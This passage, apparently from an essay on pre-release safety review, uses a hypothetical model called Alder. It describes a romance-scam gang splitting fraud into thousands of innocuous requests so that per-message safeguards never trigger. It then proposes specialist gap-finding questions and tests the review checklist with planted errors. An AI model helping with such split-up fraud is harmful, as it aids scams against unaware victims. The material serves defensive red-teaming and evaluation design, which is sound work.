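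A gang that runs romance scams does not need to ask for anything like that. It can ask Alder for a warm reply to a widow who enjoys gardening, then another the next day, and keep up 5,000 correspondences like this at once. Money comes up only after several weeks, and a member of the gang can write that message. The earlier requests give no grounds for refusal, because someone writing to a friend might make the same requests. The harm comes from the number of messages and what the gang does with them.

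The second checkers come from other fields, but each has a narrow task. The statistician counts the harmful answers correctly. The psychologist looks for harm to the person using Alder, but the victim here is someone else, who does not know that Alder is involved. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that their own criteria have a similar limit, since a report can meet them even if its risk assessment is highly flawed.

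A fraud investigator could find the gap if asked an open question, such as "How would the people you investigate use this model, and what would we see if they did?" Asking "Is our threat model realistic?" would direct the investigator's attention to the scenarios the team had already thought of. The investigator should answer in writing before seeing the threat model or the test requests. They would probably describe weeks of ordinary conversation, and the safeguards team would then realise that none of its tests lasts longer than one message.

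Partnership on AI recommends something close to this, with outside experts and affected users looking for gaps during red-teaming. Alder's developer could add the open question as a ninth item, due by day 5:

- **Evidence:** written answers from three specialists in different fields.
- **Procedure:** read-do, because the specialists and their answers will be new each time.
- **Checkers:** a policy analyst lists the harms that the specialists describe, and a social scientist makes a separate list from the same answers.
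- **What the specialists may see beforehand:** what Alder can do and who will have access to it, but not the threat model. The social scientist sees only their answers.
- **Expiry:** the answers expire if Alder gains a new tool or a new group of customers.
- **Stop rule:** no release until the release lead has either named a test for each harm or signed a reason for going ahead without one.

In this case the release lead might limit how many conversations each account can hold at once, and release Alder on that condition while the team builds a longer test. The gang could open more accounts, so the limit would only make the fraud more expensive.

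The ninth item gives less assurance than the other eight. Checkers can confirm that three specialists answered, but not that the company asked the right three. A virologist, a network engineer and a clinician might all have missed romance fraud. Choosing a fraud investigator is easy here because the example is invented and the answer is known. Specialists will also describe harms that never happen, and a team that built a test for every harm they described might never release a model.

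### Testing the list with planted errors

Alder's developer could try the checklist on a copy of the files from its previous release. Someone who won't be reviewing the files plants 20 errors in the copy and keeps a sealed record of them. They might swap in a result from an older snapshot, delete 40 answers, add an account to the access list or remove the reply to a tester's concern. Reviewers then work through the checklist in the time a real review would allow. The developer counts how many of the errors they find and how often they report an error that isn't there. It should keep the altered files separate from the real ones.

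Twenty errors give only a rough estimate of the share of errors a reviewer would find in the long run. The ranges below are 95% Wilson confidence intervals.

| Errors found | Share found | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 50% | 30% to 70% |
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| 17 of 20 | 85% | 64% to 95% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |

A reviewer who finds 14 of the 20 errors might normally miss half of them, or only about one in seven. Even a perfect score is not conclusive, since a reviewer who misses one in seven errors in the long run would still find all 20 about 1 time in 20.

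Comparing single reviewers with pairs takes more data. If one person finds 14 of the 20 errors and a pair finds 17, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 45% of the time (Fisher's exact test). To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 70% to 85%, the developer would need about 120 results from single reviewers and 120 from pairs. With 20 errors in each set of files, this would take six people working alone and six pairs, or 18 people. If the improvement were only as large as in the 2026 trial with nurses, from 66.3% to 77.7%, the developer would need about 240 results from each group, or 12 people working alone and 12 pairs.

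These numbers are probably too low, because the calculation treats every result as independent. In practice, careful reviewers find more errors of every kind, and most reviewers miss a well-hidden error. The developer should randomly assign people to work alone or in pairs and tell them which it will be, because knowing that a colleague will also check can change how hard someone looks. It could also give some single reviewers twice the usual time, since a pair uses twice as many working hours and one person with those hours might find just as many errors.

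A small test is better at exposing a badly written checklist item than at comparing single reviewers with pairs. Suppose six people review the same files alone and none notices the extra account on the access list. If each had a 70% chance of finding it, all six would miss it less than 1 time in 1,000. The developer should check the item's wording, or whether reviewers can open the access list, before continuing the comparison. It can then correct the item and repeat the test with people who have not seen the files.

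The reviewers will know they are being tested, which may make them more careful than they would be on day 14 of a real review. To avoid planting only errors that the list already covers, the developer could ask someone who has never seen the list to plant half the errors. The developer could then report the results for the two halves separately.

The open question needs a different test, because it is meant to find harms that nobody has put in the files. The developer could choose a form of misuse that it discovered after releasing an earlier model and has never made public. It would describe that earlier model to ten specialists from different fields, without mentioning the misuse, and count how many suggest it. If two do, three specialists chosen at random from the ten would include at least one of those two only 53% of the time. Asking six would raise that to 87%.
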